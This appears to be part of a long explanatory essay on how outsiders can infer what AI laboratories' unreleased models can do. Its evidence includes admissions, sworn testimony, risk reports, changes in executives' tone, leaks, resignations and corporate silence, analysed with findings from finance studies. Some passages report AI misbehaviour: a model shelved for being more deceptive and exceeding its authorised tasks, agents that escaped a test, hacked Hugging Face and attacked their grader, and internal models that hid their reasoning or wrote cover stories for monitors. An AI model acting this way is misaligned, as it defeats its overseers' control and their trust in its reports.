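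| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | – | until the experts verified AGI | until 2030, up to a total cap |

The 2025 version came much closer to meeting Spence's condition. OpenAI could end its revenue-sharing payments by reaching AGI, but only if the experts agreed that it had. A true declaration could have saved it a lot of money, while a false one would have gained it nothing and risked a humiliating public rejection. Microsoft also stood to gain something from a declaration, because until OpenAI made one, any models Microsoft built towards AGI with OpenAI's technology were subject to limits on computing power.

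OpenAI is not known to have submitted any system to the panel, although Altman told Forbes during these months that the company had more or less built AGI. He risked nothing by saying so in an interview, whereas experts would have judged a claim made to the panel. The lack of a known submission is fairly good evidence that OpenAI did not have a system it expected the panel to accept. It isn't conclusive, because the company might have wanted to avoid a fight with a shareholder that held a stake of about 27%.

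According to the terms Microsoft (2026) published in April, declaring AGI would neither benefit nor hurt OpenAI under this contract.

### Admissions against interest

Courts normally exclude second-hand statements, but US federal courts make an exception for some that were strongly against the interest of the person who made them, if that person can't testify. The reasoning is that people rarely say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. This applies to executives too, if the statement actually hurts them. Calling their own model dangerous may not, because it may excite investors, but few people the company wants to please would welcome an admission that the model is worse than a competitor's.

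International Business Times UK reported that on 10 November 2026 Musk called Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Musk usually praises his products, so this admission is strong evidence that Grok 4.8 was weaker. Suppose he would say this 20% of the time if it were true and 1% of the time if it were false. The statement is then 20 times as likely if Grok 4.8 was weaker, and a listener who had thought the two models equally likely to be ahead should become about 95% sure that Opus 5.5 was.

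The admission hurt Musk less than it might seem, because users would soon have compared the two models themselves. He also predicted that the next model, Grok 5, would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. Admitting a weakness that is about to become public can make a speaker sound candid just before he makes a claim that nobody can check yet.

It makes sense to judge the two claims separately. Given his record with dates, Musk would probably have said much the same about Grok 5 regardless of its early results. He did at least name a rival model and give a deadline, which falls between 10 January and 10 February 2027. Even if Grok 5 meets the deadline, Anthropic may have released something better by then.

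OpenAI made a more damaging admission in September 2026. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive than earlier models and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

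OpenAI gave up a product launch and admitted to a safety problem while the FTC was investigating the company. A company with a sound model would have had little reason to do either, so the admission is strong evidence that something was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, but weaker evidence of what was wrong. Rival laboratories had endorsed a slower pace two weeks earlier, and a company whose model was disappointing or too expensive to run might have preferred to cite safety. The specific faults make that explanation less likely, because calling a product "deceptive" makes it look bad.

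Outsiders can learn little from the admission about how capable the model was. A model can fail an alignment test because it is clever enough to mislead its testers or because it is too careless to respect limits. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the problem did not delay the company for long.

### What executives said under oath

The spring 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in Oakland, California, let outsiders compare public remarks with sworn ones. Witnesses commit perjury if they knowingly lie under oath about something important to the case. They also have to answer a lawyer's precise questions, which may matter more, because an interviewer rarely insists on a yes or no.

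On 4 March, Musk wrote on X that Tesla "will be one of the companies to make AGI". Electrek's *Musk's AI empire is unraveling* reports that less than eight weeks later, a lawyer asked him under oath whether Tesla had any concrete plans to pursue AGI, and he answered "No." Both statements could be true, since a person can expect a company to achieve something it has not planned in detail. But most people who read the post would have assumed that Tesla was working on AGI.

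The sworn answer is the better guide because lying under oath is riskier, but it was not free of bias. OpenAI's lawyers were portraying Musk as a competitor who had sued because OpenAI threatened his own AI business. Admitting that Tesla was also trying to build AGI would have helped them, so Musk had a reason to deny it even under oath.

Musk made a more damaging admission when he testified that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology, according to *Under-Oath Elon Musk Seems to Run a Different Company*. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The answer embarrassed a company that presents itself as a leader in AI, and it gives outsiders a reason to credit some of Grok's past performance to OpenAI's research, though the word "partly" doesn't show how much.

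Lawsuits also make private messages public. When Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, the company said this would avoid a future conflict of interest with Tesla. In an email that December, he put OpenAI's chance of mattering alongside Google at "0%. Not 1%" without a dramatic change in its execution and resources. OpenAI published the email after he sued. Few outsiders could have guessed from the announcement that Musk, a co-founder, had so little faith in the company.

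Private statements are more likely to be sincere than public ones, but they are not necessarily more accurate. Musk's email is convincing evidence of what he believed, because he had no public audience to impress. It was weaker as a forecast. OpenAI did get much more money, but four years later it released ChatGPT and Google was trying to catch up.

Other evidence in the trial concerned Altman's general honesty. Fortune (2026) reports that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, confirmed writing a memo to the board in 2023 that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Helen Toner, a former board member, also testified about his honesty and candour. Sutskever was helping to remove Altman when he wrote the memo, and later said he regretted his part in the removal. The accusations are a reason to rely less on Altman's unsupported word, but they concern how he treated his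 colleagues and the board, and do not show whether his remarks about AGI were too bold or too modest.

The jury sided with OpenAI after less than two hours. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) explains that the company's lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, so the verdict didn't settle which witnesses had told the truth. The lawyers also had little reason to ask what OpenAI's newest models could do, because the case was about whether the company had betrayed its charitable mission.

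### Interviews, system cards and risk reports

Executives rarely testify, but their companies regularly publish technical documents. After Amodei overstated how much of Anthropic's code AI was writing, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's post that he still believed claims in the company's system cards when they were specific, precise and not speculative, because "there are more mechanisms that prevent falsehoods". He did not list the mechanisms, but some are easy to see. Several people usually write and check a system card, including the staff who ran the tests. Employees and outside researchers can compare its numbers with their own. The claims are also in writing, so it is harder for the company to say later that it meant something else.

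Greenblatt did not trust everything a company publishes this much. He argued that if Anthropic thinks the share of code written by AI is important, it should publish the figure in a document of this kind and explain exactly how the company measured it. He also suspected that the company's leaders sometimes left convenient misunderstandings uncorrected. Precise documents don't prevent that, because a company can publish a correct number and still let a more impressive one circulate.

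In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, according to Brinsa. But METR, which treated the polls as very loose evidence, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. An executive could truthfully tell an interviewer, "our people say they're 12 times faster", and many listeners would conclude that AI progress had sped up twelvefold.

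Greenblatt worried that criticism like his might discourage executives from making specific predictions at all, as legal penalties can. He promised to praise executives who made such predictions.

System cards usually accompany a release, so outsiders learn little from them about models that stay internal. They learn more from risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the unreleased Model 2 as well as the public Mythos 5. Its numbered claims use graded wording, for example that the models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities that they hide from their developers. It also lists limitations, including that models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, which an executive who wanted only to reassure people would not volunteer.

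Even so, the public version gave readers too favourable a picture of how well Anthropic monitored its models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. They read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even if every sentence in the public report was accurate, readers would still have overestimated the monitoring because they could not see the withheld examples.

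METR's reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Allowing such harsh criticism to be published a month before Anthropic's public offering made the company's other disclosures somewhat more believable.

Jurkovic and colleagues had no access to the models and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. This gives a rough upper limit, from informed outsiders, on what Anthropic's internal models could do in July 2026. The limit is already out of date, because the company's November model scores well above the models the report covered.

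## Changes in tone

Executives who publish no test results and take no legal risk may still reveal something about unreleased capabilities when their tone changes. Abnormal tone is the part of a speaker's optimism or pessimism that known facts and past habit do not explain. To measure it, an outsider estimates how optimistic the speaker would normally sound after the latest public news and subtracts that from how optimistic the speaker actually sounds.

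Suppose a listener rates three interviews for enthusiasm on a scale from 0 to 10. The ratings are invented.

| Speaker | Usual rating | Expected after this week's news | Actual rating | Abnormal tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual enthusiast, ordinary week | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Reserved speaker, ordinary week | 3 | 3 | 8 | +5 |
| Reserved speaker, just after publishing a record test score | 3 | 7 | 8 | +1 |

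All three interviews sound equally enthusiastic, but only the second needs much explaining.

Subtracting a speaker's usual tone removes any bias that stays the same. A founder's natural optimism and a company's constant need for money were there last year too, so they can't explain why the founder sounds different this year. But a new bias would remain. If the reserved speaker in the second row is about to sell shares, for example, the sale could account for all five points. A change of tone is therefore evidence that something has changed, which might be the laboratory's results but might also be the speaker's incentives, audience or mood.

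### Earnings calls and press releases

Researchers have tested these ideas mostly on listed companies, whose managers hold an earnings call every quarter to present results and answer analysts' questions. Later earnings then show whether the managers' tone was justified.

In *Earnings conference calls and stock returns* (2012), Price, Doran and colleagues compared the positive and negative words in calls from 2004 to 2007. Share prices moved with the tone. Over the 60 trading days after a call, tone predicted returns better than the earnings surprise, the gap between a company's reported earnings and analysts' forecasts.

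In *When Managers Change Their Tone, Analysts and Investors Change Their Tune* (2020), Druz, Petzev and colleagues write that earlier studies linking the tone of earnings calls to later earnings had not separated the managers' tone from that of the press release or the analysts' questions. They isolated the managers' tone in 100,000 calls from 2003 to 2016. For each call, they measured how negative the managers' words were and subtracted the previous quarter's figure.

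When managers became more negative on earnings calls, the company's later earnings tended to be lower, and analysts disagreed more about the next quarter. When managers became less negative, the opposite followed, but only weakly. Druz and colleagues had expected this difference, because managers prefer to speak positively and need a stronger reason to sound gloomier. Investors underreacted to the gloomier calls, and a trading strategy that exploited this earned about 0.3% a month after adjusting for risk.

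Tone in the previous quarter is a crude measure of an executive's usual tone. *Tips and Tells from Managers* (Druz, Wagner and Zeckhauser, 2015), an earlier version of the research, adjusted for the company's recent performance and for how negative each chief executive usually sounded. The tone left unexplained, or "tone surprise", also predicted earnings.

Unusual optimism can be a bad sign. Huang, Teoh and Zhang (2014), in *Tone Management*, studied 14,475 annual earnings press releases from 1997 to 2007. They measured tone as positive words minus negative words, divided by all words. The average release had about four more positive than negative words per thousand. They then predicted each release's tone from 13 public facts about the company, such as its profits, size and age, and counted the difference between actual and predicted tone as abnormal. One standard deviation of abnormal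 tone was about seven words per thousand. An increase of that size went with these changes:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Earnings one year later | lower by 0.20% of the company's assets |
| Earnings three years later | lower by 0.41% of assets, or about 11% of the median company's earnings |
| Odds of correcting the accounts within two years because of irregularities | 11.3% higher |
| Probability of a large share issue within a year | 9% higher |

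Share prices rose when the optimistic releases came out and fell over the next two quarters. Huang and colleagues concluded that managers were using tone to mislead investors. Companies that were granting stock options tended to sound gloomier than the facts warranted, which supports this conclusion. An option usually lets an executive buy shares later at the price on the grant date, so executives benefit if that price is low.

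But the effects are small for any single company. About 3.9% of the companies had to correct their accounts within two years because of irregularities, and an 11.3% increase in the odds raises that to only 4.3%. The 13 public facts explained 4.4% of the variation in tone, so almost all of a release's tone counted as abnormal, including chance differences in wording.

Rahman (2017), in *The Information Content of Discretionary Tone in Interim Management Statements*, found no sign of deliberate deception. Rahman read 1,032 short trading updates by UK companies from 2008 to 2013 and classified each statement by hand. In third-quarter updates, unusual optimism predicted higher earnings and cash flow at the end of the year. In first-quarter updates, abnormal tone was mostly noise. Rahman attributes this difference to managers being more careful when readers will soon be able to check their statements.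 Even late in the year, unusually negative statements were informative about both earnings and cash flow, but unusually positive ones were informative only about earnings.

Optimism predicted worse results in one study and better results in another. The findings on pessimism are more consistent. A manager who sounds gloomier than usual generally has bad news, except when a low share price would suit the company.

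In *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012) looked for signs of lying in US earnings calls, starting from about 30,000 transcripts. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later had to make serious corrections to the accounts it covered. Executives on these calls referred more often to general knowledge and used fewer moderately positive words, while chief executives used extremely positive words more often. When tested on calls that had not been used to build them, the language-based models performed 6% to 16% better than random guessing. Huang and colleagues add that this linguistic measure predicted accounting manipulation better than a standard accounting measure.

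A test that does better than guessing can still be weak evidence about one speaker. If a test flags 60% of deceptive calls and 40% of honest ones, and 5% of all calls are deceptive, a flag raises the probability that a particular call is deceptive from 5% to only about 7%.

### Applying the studies to AI companies

Outsiders can learn most by comparing executives' statements with their own earlier ones and paying most attention to changes that go against the executives' interest. Rahman's result also suggests that an executive's tone is stronger evidence about a model due for release next month than about one that will stay internal.

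Bad news is harder to identify in AI executives' statements than in those of most other executives. A gloomy manager at a shoe company probably expects poor sales, but an AI executive who sounds gloomier may have either a disappointing model or a frighteningly good one. A word count would score "dangerous" as negative, although investors may hear it as a sign of power, which is why critics treat such warnings as marketing. A test that counts extreme praise as a sign of deception would also regularly flag much of the industry, because many executives routinely call their products astonishing.

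The finance studies found small average effects across thousands of companies. Only a handful of people lead the top AI laboratories, and they address different audiences at irregular intervals, in essays, podcasts and posts. Amodei will sound different in a policy essay than in a podcast interview. Anthropic's stock-market listing should make changes in tone easier to interpret, because a listed company has to report every quarter and analysts will be able to compare its executives' answers from one call to the next.

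When a model stays internal, outsiders also have no later result, like next year's earnings, to check an executive's tone against. They therefore can't measure how often a particular executive's change of tone was justified, and have to rely on the few episodes in which later releases or disclosures showed what the laboratory had.

### January 2025: excitement at OpenAI

The rumours that Altman denied on 20 January 2025 were based partly on a perceived change in tone. Gwern Branwen, whose theory started many of them, had noticed that people at OpenAI had suddenly become almost euphoric online. Branwen thought this was because they had watched their models improve rapidly from GPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot model, to o3, and could see the improvement continuing.

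Branwen's comment was a claim about what OpenAI's staff believed. Branwen later added that OpenAI had not achieved AGI and was not about to. Thane Ruthenis, who writes on the AI Alignment Forum, pointed out that many people who shared the comment reported that OpenAI was close to superintelligence, when Branwen had suggested only that its staff might feel close to it.

Ruthenis argued that much of the excitement came from several anonymous accounts on X rather than from OpenAI. These accounts had begun presenting themselves as insiders without offering proof. They hinted that a new model had finished training and had scared researchers. When the press reported that OpenAI had built a specialised biology model, the accounts adjusted their story so that the secret breakthrough also concerned health and longevity. They then promised superintelligence in "weeks, not years", but went quiet after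 Altman complained about the hype.

One of the accounts claimed to be blackmailing senior people at OpenAI into letting it leak secrets. Another seemed to be getting its information from the first. Ruthenis found no OpenAI employee who had joined in under a real name. Noam Brown, the one confirmed researcher who had spoken up, was trying to calm people down.

Ruthenis leaned slightly towards thinking that OpenAI had organised the campaign, because a dramatic news story about its "PhD-level superagents" appeared within days. But the timing could have been a coincidence, and anonymous accounts have their own obvious motive, which is to attract attention. Ruthenis also noted that a company on the verge of AGI would hardly need such tricks.

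Branwen and Ruthenis were partly talking about different people. Branwen's list of excited staff included Altman and Brown and excluded the best-known anonymous accounts. Later events allow a separate verdict on each group's claims:

| Claim in January 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff were watching reasoning models improve quickly | OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April, and in July its experimental model reached a gold-medal score on Olympiad problems |
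| Staff might feel that a model such as o4 or o5 would automate AI research | o4-mini did not, and in August 2026 Anthropic still put the speedup of its research from AI at slightly less than two |
| Superintelligence would arrive within weeks | It had not arrived by late 2026 |

Branwen was right about what the staff had seen and about the direction of progress. If the staff believed that automated research was one or two models away, they were too optimistic. The anonymous accounts were wrong. People with no access to OpenAI could have posted the same things whatever its models could do, so the posts had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

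The real employees' enthusiasm was not very unusual either. OpenAI had published o3's remarkable scores on 20 December, four weeks before Branwen's comment, and anyone who had read them could guess why its researchers were cheerful. On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, a downloadable reasoning model that performed about as well as o1, so outsiders could then see for themselves that the method worked. This public news explained most of the staff's optimism, which was therefore only weak evidence of something hidden.

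Leak accounts had become an established part of the industry by 2026. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* traces a typical rumour from "leo", an account with a good record, to a larger account that collects such posts, and then to investors and other writers who add their own theories. A reader may see the claim five times even though it has only one source. One rumour in the article was that Anthropic was testing Fable 5.1 with some users, and the company later released a model of that name. Another was an analyst's theory that Anthropic had already trained Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. Leakers can find traces of a forthcoming product in apps and test accounts. A model that only a company's own staff use leaves fewer traces, so rumours about it deserve less trust.

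### September 2026: the call to slow down

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. Berkowitz gives the times of their statements. *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (Bensinger and Seetharaman, 2026) and *AI's existential crisis explodes but AI companies plunge ahead anyway* (Hof, 2026) describe the days before.

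| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra and admits that it is finding its models harder to control and monitor |
| By 7 September | OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls for a slowdown in AI research |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigns and accuses AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives" |
| 11 September | Altman reportedly tells staff that OpenAI is considering a slowdown, and tells Fortune that it won't go public this year |
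| 12 September, 10 a.m. | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 11 a.m. | Musk: "Dario is right" |
| 12:30 p.m. | Altman: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" |
| 7 p.m. | Hassabis: the essay "points towards the right path forward" |

Amodei had used alarming language before. In January, SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted a passage in which he wrote that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. In June, he complained that governments were too slow, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

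In September, Amodei also asked the companies to slow down, which was the one departure from his usual tone. He wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time, but that he had changed his mind "over the last few months".

Musk's change was sharper. According to Berkowitz, he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, although he signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. Hassabis committed to the least, approving of the essay's direction but saying the details needed work.

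### Did they see something?

One explanation is that the four men had seen alarming results from their unreleased models. Amodei lent this some support when he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. Later disclosures partly support his claim. Anthropic's internal model from September was well ahead of the one from August, and both companies' pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before. But OpenAI's speedup began in about February, and METR found no matching break in the general capability indexes.

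The explanation fits Musk poorly. Two months later he admitted that xAI's forthcoming model was not as good as one Anthropic had already released, so the strength of his own company's models was probably not what moved him in September.

Amodei's second reason was security incidents. Over the summer, OpenAI revealed that AI agents had escaped from a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Amodei said the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that was grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

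Outsiders already knew about the Hugging Face attack, so an executive who changed his tone because of it was not revealing a secret. But the companies may have known about other attacks. Four days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed six more, following press reports of wider unauthorised activity. The executives may therefore have had private information in September, but it would have been about how badly their models could behave rather than how close AGI was.

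Public pressure explains the timing better. Coxon's posts had gone viral, data centres were unpopular, and the midterm elections were less than two months away. Members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. This would also explain why companies with very different models spoke up on the same day. But public pressure can't be the full explanation, because Pachocki called for a slowdown before Coxon resigned, and more than 1,100 employees had asked for something similar in July.

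Critics suspected commercial motives. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that everyone slow down. In *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accusing Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic.

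The leading company can gain from a slowdown that preserves its lead, but the companies behind it then have a reason to object. Musk had a possible motive for agreeing, since Anthropic was a major customer of his data centres. Altman's position is harder to explain by commercial interest, because OpenAI was behind Anthropic and he had just put off a share sale that could have valued OpenAI at more than $1 trillion.

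The companies' conduct changed less than their language. In August OpenAI said it would slow the development of Astra because of cybersecurity concerns, yet it released the model on the same day it described its difficulties in controlling such systems. Hof counted new releases from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek in the week of Coxon's resignation. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Altman promised to do the same, but neither commitment required the companies to stop training stronger models.

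No single explanation accounts for all four statements. Amodei's account of faster progress is probably sincere and partly right, and the public pressure probably determined when he and the others spoke. To an outsider, the statements make it somewhat more likely that OpenAI and Anthropic had unusually strong internal models, but they don't support the same conclusion about xAI or Google DeepMind.

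### When agreement is one signal repeated

Agreement among four rivals may not amount to four independent pieces of evidence. Suppose an outsider thought there was a 10% chance that the laboratories had seen something extraordinary, and that each executive's statement was three times as likely if they had. Treating the four statements as independent would raise that chance to 90%, while treating them as a single piece of evidence would raise it to only 25%.

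If the four statements were independent, the outsider could multiply their likelihood ratios. The result is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 81:9, or a probability of 90%. If Musk, Altman and Hassabis would have endorsed Amodei's essay regardless of what their own laboratories had, only Amodei's statement counts as evidence, and the odds rise to just 3:9, or a probability of 25%.

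| Statements that count as independent | Probability that they had seen something |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 90% |

The September statements belong near the top of this table. Musk and Altman named Amodei in their posts, Hassabis cited Amodei's essay, and Berkowitz quotes none of the three reporting results of his own. OpenAI's statements come closest to a second, separate signal, because Pachocki and Altman had both raised the idea of a slowdown before Amodei published. But they had seen the same public events as Amodei, so their signal was not fully independent of his.

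A likelihood ratio of three may also be too high. If Amodei had a 30% chance of writing such an essay under public pressure even with ordinary models, and a 60% chance with extraordinary ones, the ratio is two. The essay alone would then raise the outsider's belief from 10% to only 18%.

The executives' agreement would have been stronger evidence if each had described a specific finding from his own laboratory. The loss records that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December come closer to that, since each company measured its own models.

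### Hassabis's "nearer and nearer"

In October 2026 Hassabis said of his forecast for AGI, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that he expected AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, a stricter standard than many executives use.

This looks like a clear change of tone from someone with no funding round to promote. How large the change was depends on which of his earlier statements it is compared with. In March 2025, according to CNBC, he expected human-level AI in five to ten years.

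| Forecast made | Time remaining | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3 to 5 years | 2028 to 2030 |
| March 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | late 2028 to late 2029 |

The midpoint is more than three years earlier than in the March forecast but barely different from the January one, so compared with January, "nearer" mostly reflects the passage of 21 months. The two earlier forecasts were made only two months apart, so they probably differ more because Hassabis was speaking loosely than because of anything DeepMind discovered in between.

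His description of the change suggests that he really had shortened his forecast. But AI made surprising public progress in 2026, especially in mathematics, and many people with no access to DeepMind's unreleased models shortened their forecasts too. His remark would be evidence about those models only if he had shortened his forecast more than an equally well-informed outsider would have.

### Resignations and staff accounts

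Employees see the internal models and usually have less reason than executives to promote them. Those who resign also give up a salary and perhaps shares, so their warnings are probably sincere.

They warn mostly about the pace of development and how well people can control it. Joe Benton, who had also recently left Anthropic, told Bensinger and Seetharaman that there was "no way to oversee them at the scale at which we're training them". Evan Hubinger, who remains at Anthropic as head of alignment science, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), so his warning was about models that did not yet exist.

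A single resignation is also less surprising than it seems, because the laboratories employ so many people. Suppose 3,000 researchers work at the leading companies, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of leaving with a public warning even when nothing unusual has happened. The public would hear such a warning in about one month out of five. Several resignations close together are less likely to be chance, but one departure can encourage others.

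The fullest account from insiders appeared in the November Axios report by Mills, which drew on more than two dozen sources. They said that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. They also said that some of the models were hard to contain in tests, and that the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

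Two dozen sources provide fewer than two dozen independent observations, because many of them presumably worked with the same few models and had talked to one another. Worried people are also more likely to speak to a reporter. The number of sources makes it unlikely that one person invented or misunderstood the story, but it adds little to what any well-placed source could have said about the models.

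The report also came out on 24 November, when the public already had strong evidence that unreleased models were ahead. Anthropic's mathematician had released the Riemann proof four days earlier, and OpenAI had published its loss record two days earlier. The sources' most informative statement may have been that no internal model had yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. People who wanted to raise the alarm had strong reason to say that one had, if they believed it.

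The 6.9-point lead in Anthropic's December charts gives a rough idea of what "far more powerful" meant. The lead is substantial, but many readers would probably have expected a larger one from that phrase.

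## Silence and refusals to answer

Executives can also say nothing about an unreleased model or refuse to answer questions about it. According to a well-known argument in economics, listeners should take such silence as bad news, because anyone with good news would have shared it. But the argument depends on conditions that AI companies seldom meet.

### The unraveling argument

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. It applies only to disclosures that outsiders can check. Suppose five AI companies have each tested a new internal model, and the scores are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Outsiders know the five scores but not which company has which. Each company can publish its score or keep quiet, and wants outsiders to think its model is as strong as possible.

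If nobody published, outsiders would assume that each model was average, at 60. The companies with 80 and 100 would do better by publishing, and their departure would lower the average of those that stayed silent:

| Scores of the silent companies | What outsiders assume about each | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
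| 20 | 20 | nobody |

Economists call this process unraveling. By the end, only the company with the worst score is silent, and outsiders know its score from its silence.

### Why unraveling stops

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that would not affect their firm's future earnings if disclosed, such as their own earnings forecasts. One of his answers was that investors can't be sure a manager has any information to share.

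In the example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a company hasn't finished testing its model, and that it can't prove this. A company with a score will now publish it only if it is 60 or more, because outsiders who hear nothing should estimate the score at about 51. A company with a 40 therefore benefits from staying silent and being mistaken for one that is still testing. The chance that a silent company is hiding a poor score is only 29%.

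Outsiders often don't know which internal models an AI company has, let alone whether it has tested them for a particular skill. They know more about routine measurements. If a company reported the same benchmark for each of its last five models but omits it for the sixth, it almost certainly has the score, so the omission is a better reason for suspicion than silence about a rumoured project.

Unraveling also stops if disclosure itself harms a company, for example by helping its competitors, as the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and publishing hurts a company as much as losing 30 points. A company with a 60 would be left with the equivalent of 30 after publishing. If it said nothing, outsiders would group it with all the companies below 60, which average 30, so it would do equally well either way. Companies above 60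 publish and those below don't. Silence is still bad news on average, but some of the silent companies have fairly good models.

### How people react to silence

Unraveling also requires listeners to draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether they do. In each round, a sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more for higher guesses, and receivers earned more for closer ones. If everyone followed the unraveling argument, senders would reveal every number above 1, and receivers would respond to silence by guessing 1.

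Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would act. If a receiver responds to silence by guessing 2.5, for instance, a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it. Receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback, which outsiders rarely get about internal AI models.

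Investors seem to be more suspicious of silence. In *Does Silence Speak*, Hollander, Pronk and Roelofsen (2010) marked by hand where managers left questions unanswered in earnings calls that 681 companies held in 2004. Managers did this regularly, and investors appeared to treat it as bad news. In *Let Me Get Back to You*, Barth, Mansouri and Woebbeking (2023) identified 1,364 three-word phrases typical of non-answers. Calls with more of this language were associated with lower share returns and with option prices that implied larger future swings in the share price.

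*Non-answers during conference calls* (Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2019), the largest of these studies, suggests that a refusal is more informative about the question than about the company's prospects. It searched about two million questions and answers from US earnings calls between 2002 and 2015 for phrases such as "we do not disclose those numbers". Managers failed to answer about 11% of questions, or three to four per call. Most of these non-answers were refusals. In the others, managers said they didn't know or, rarely, offered to discuss the matter later.

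| Circumstance | Change in the share of questions left unanswered |
|---|---|
| The question concerns a product | up 6.5 percentage points |
| The question concerns future performance | up 6 points |
| The same, in the year before a share or debt offering | up 1 further point |
| The company's future profitability is one standard deviation higher | down 0.2 to 0.4 points |

Suppose a company with ordinary prospects leaves 11% of questions unanswered, and one with prospects a standard deviation worse leaves 11.4%. The weaker company is then only 1.04 times as likely to refuse a given question, so a single refusal is almost no evidence of worse prospects. Managers also left more questions unanswered in competitive markets, especially questions about products, as Verrecchia's argument would predict.

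These figures are approximate because the software made mistakes. In a test sample, it missed about a fifth of the non-answers, and about four in ten of the responses it flagged actually answered the question. It also could not detect evasions that lacked a telltale phrase, such as when Musk interrupted analysts mid-question on a Tesla earnings call in May 2018.

In a 2023 revision of the paper, Gow and colleagues report that managers were also more likely to avoid questions about performance, though this tendency was weaker when the news was good. Refusing to discuss last quarter's sales is therefore a better sign of trouble than refusing to discuss the next product.

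Professional analysts may learn little from silence or refusals to answer. Liang and Carrasco Kind (2025), in *How do managers' non-responses during earnings calls affect analyst forecasts*, used two language models to find non-answers in 10,976 calls by large US companies from 2019 to 2024. They reasoned that a refusal could help analysts by warning them of bad news, or confuse them by leaving them without information. The results supported the second possibility. After calls with more non-answers, analysts' earnings forecasts were less accurate and differed more from one another. The effect was concentrated in several groups of companies, including those that spent heavily on research, and came mainly from outright refusals. AI laboratories spend very heavily on research, so their refusals may be particularly hard to interpret.

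### When the best news also stays secret

In Verrecchia's model, publishing costs every company the same amount, so the companies with the best news still publish. In AI, the cost can rise with the value of the discovery. A company with a mediocre model loses little by describing it, but a company that has found a much better training method could lose its lead if competitors learned that the method works.

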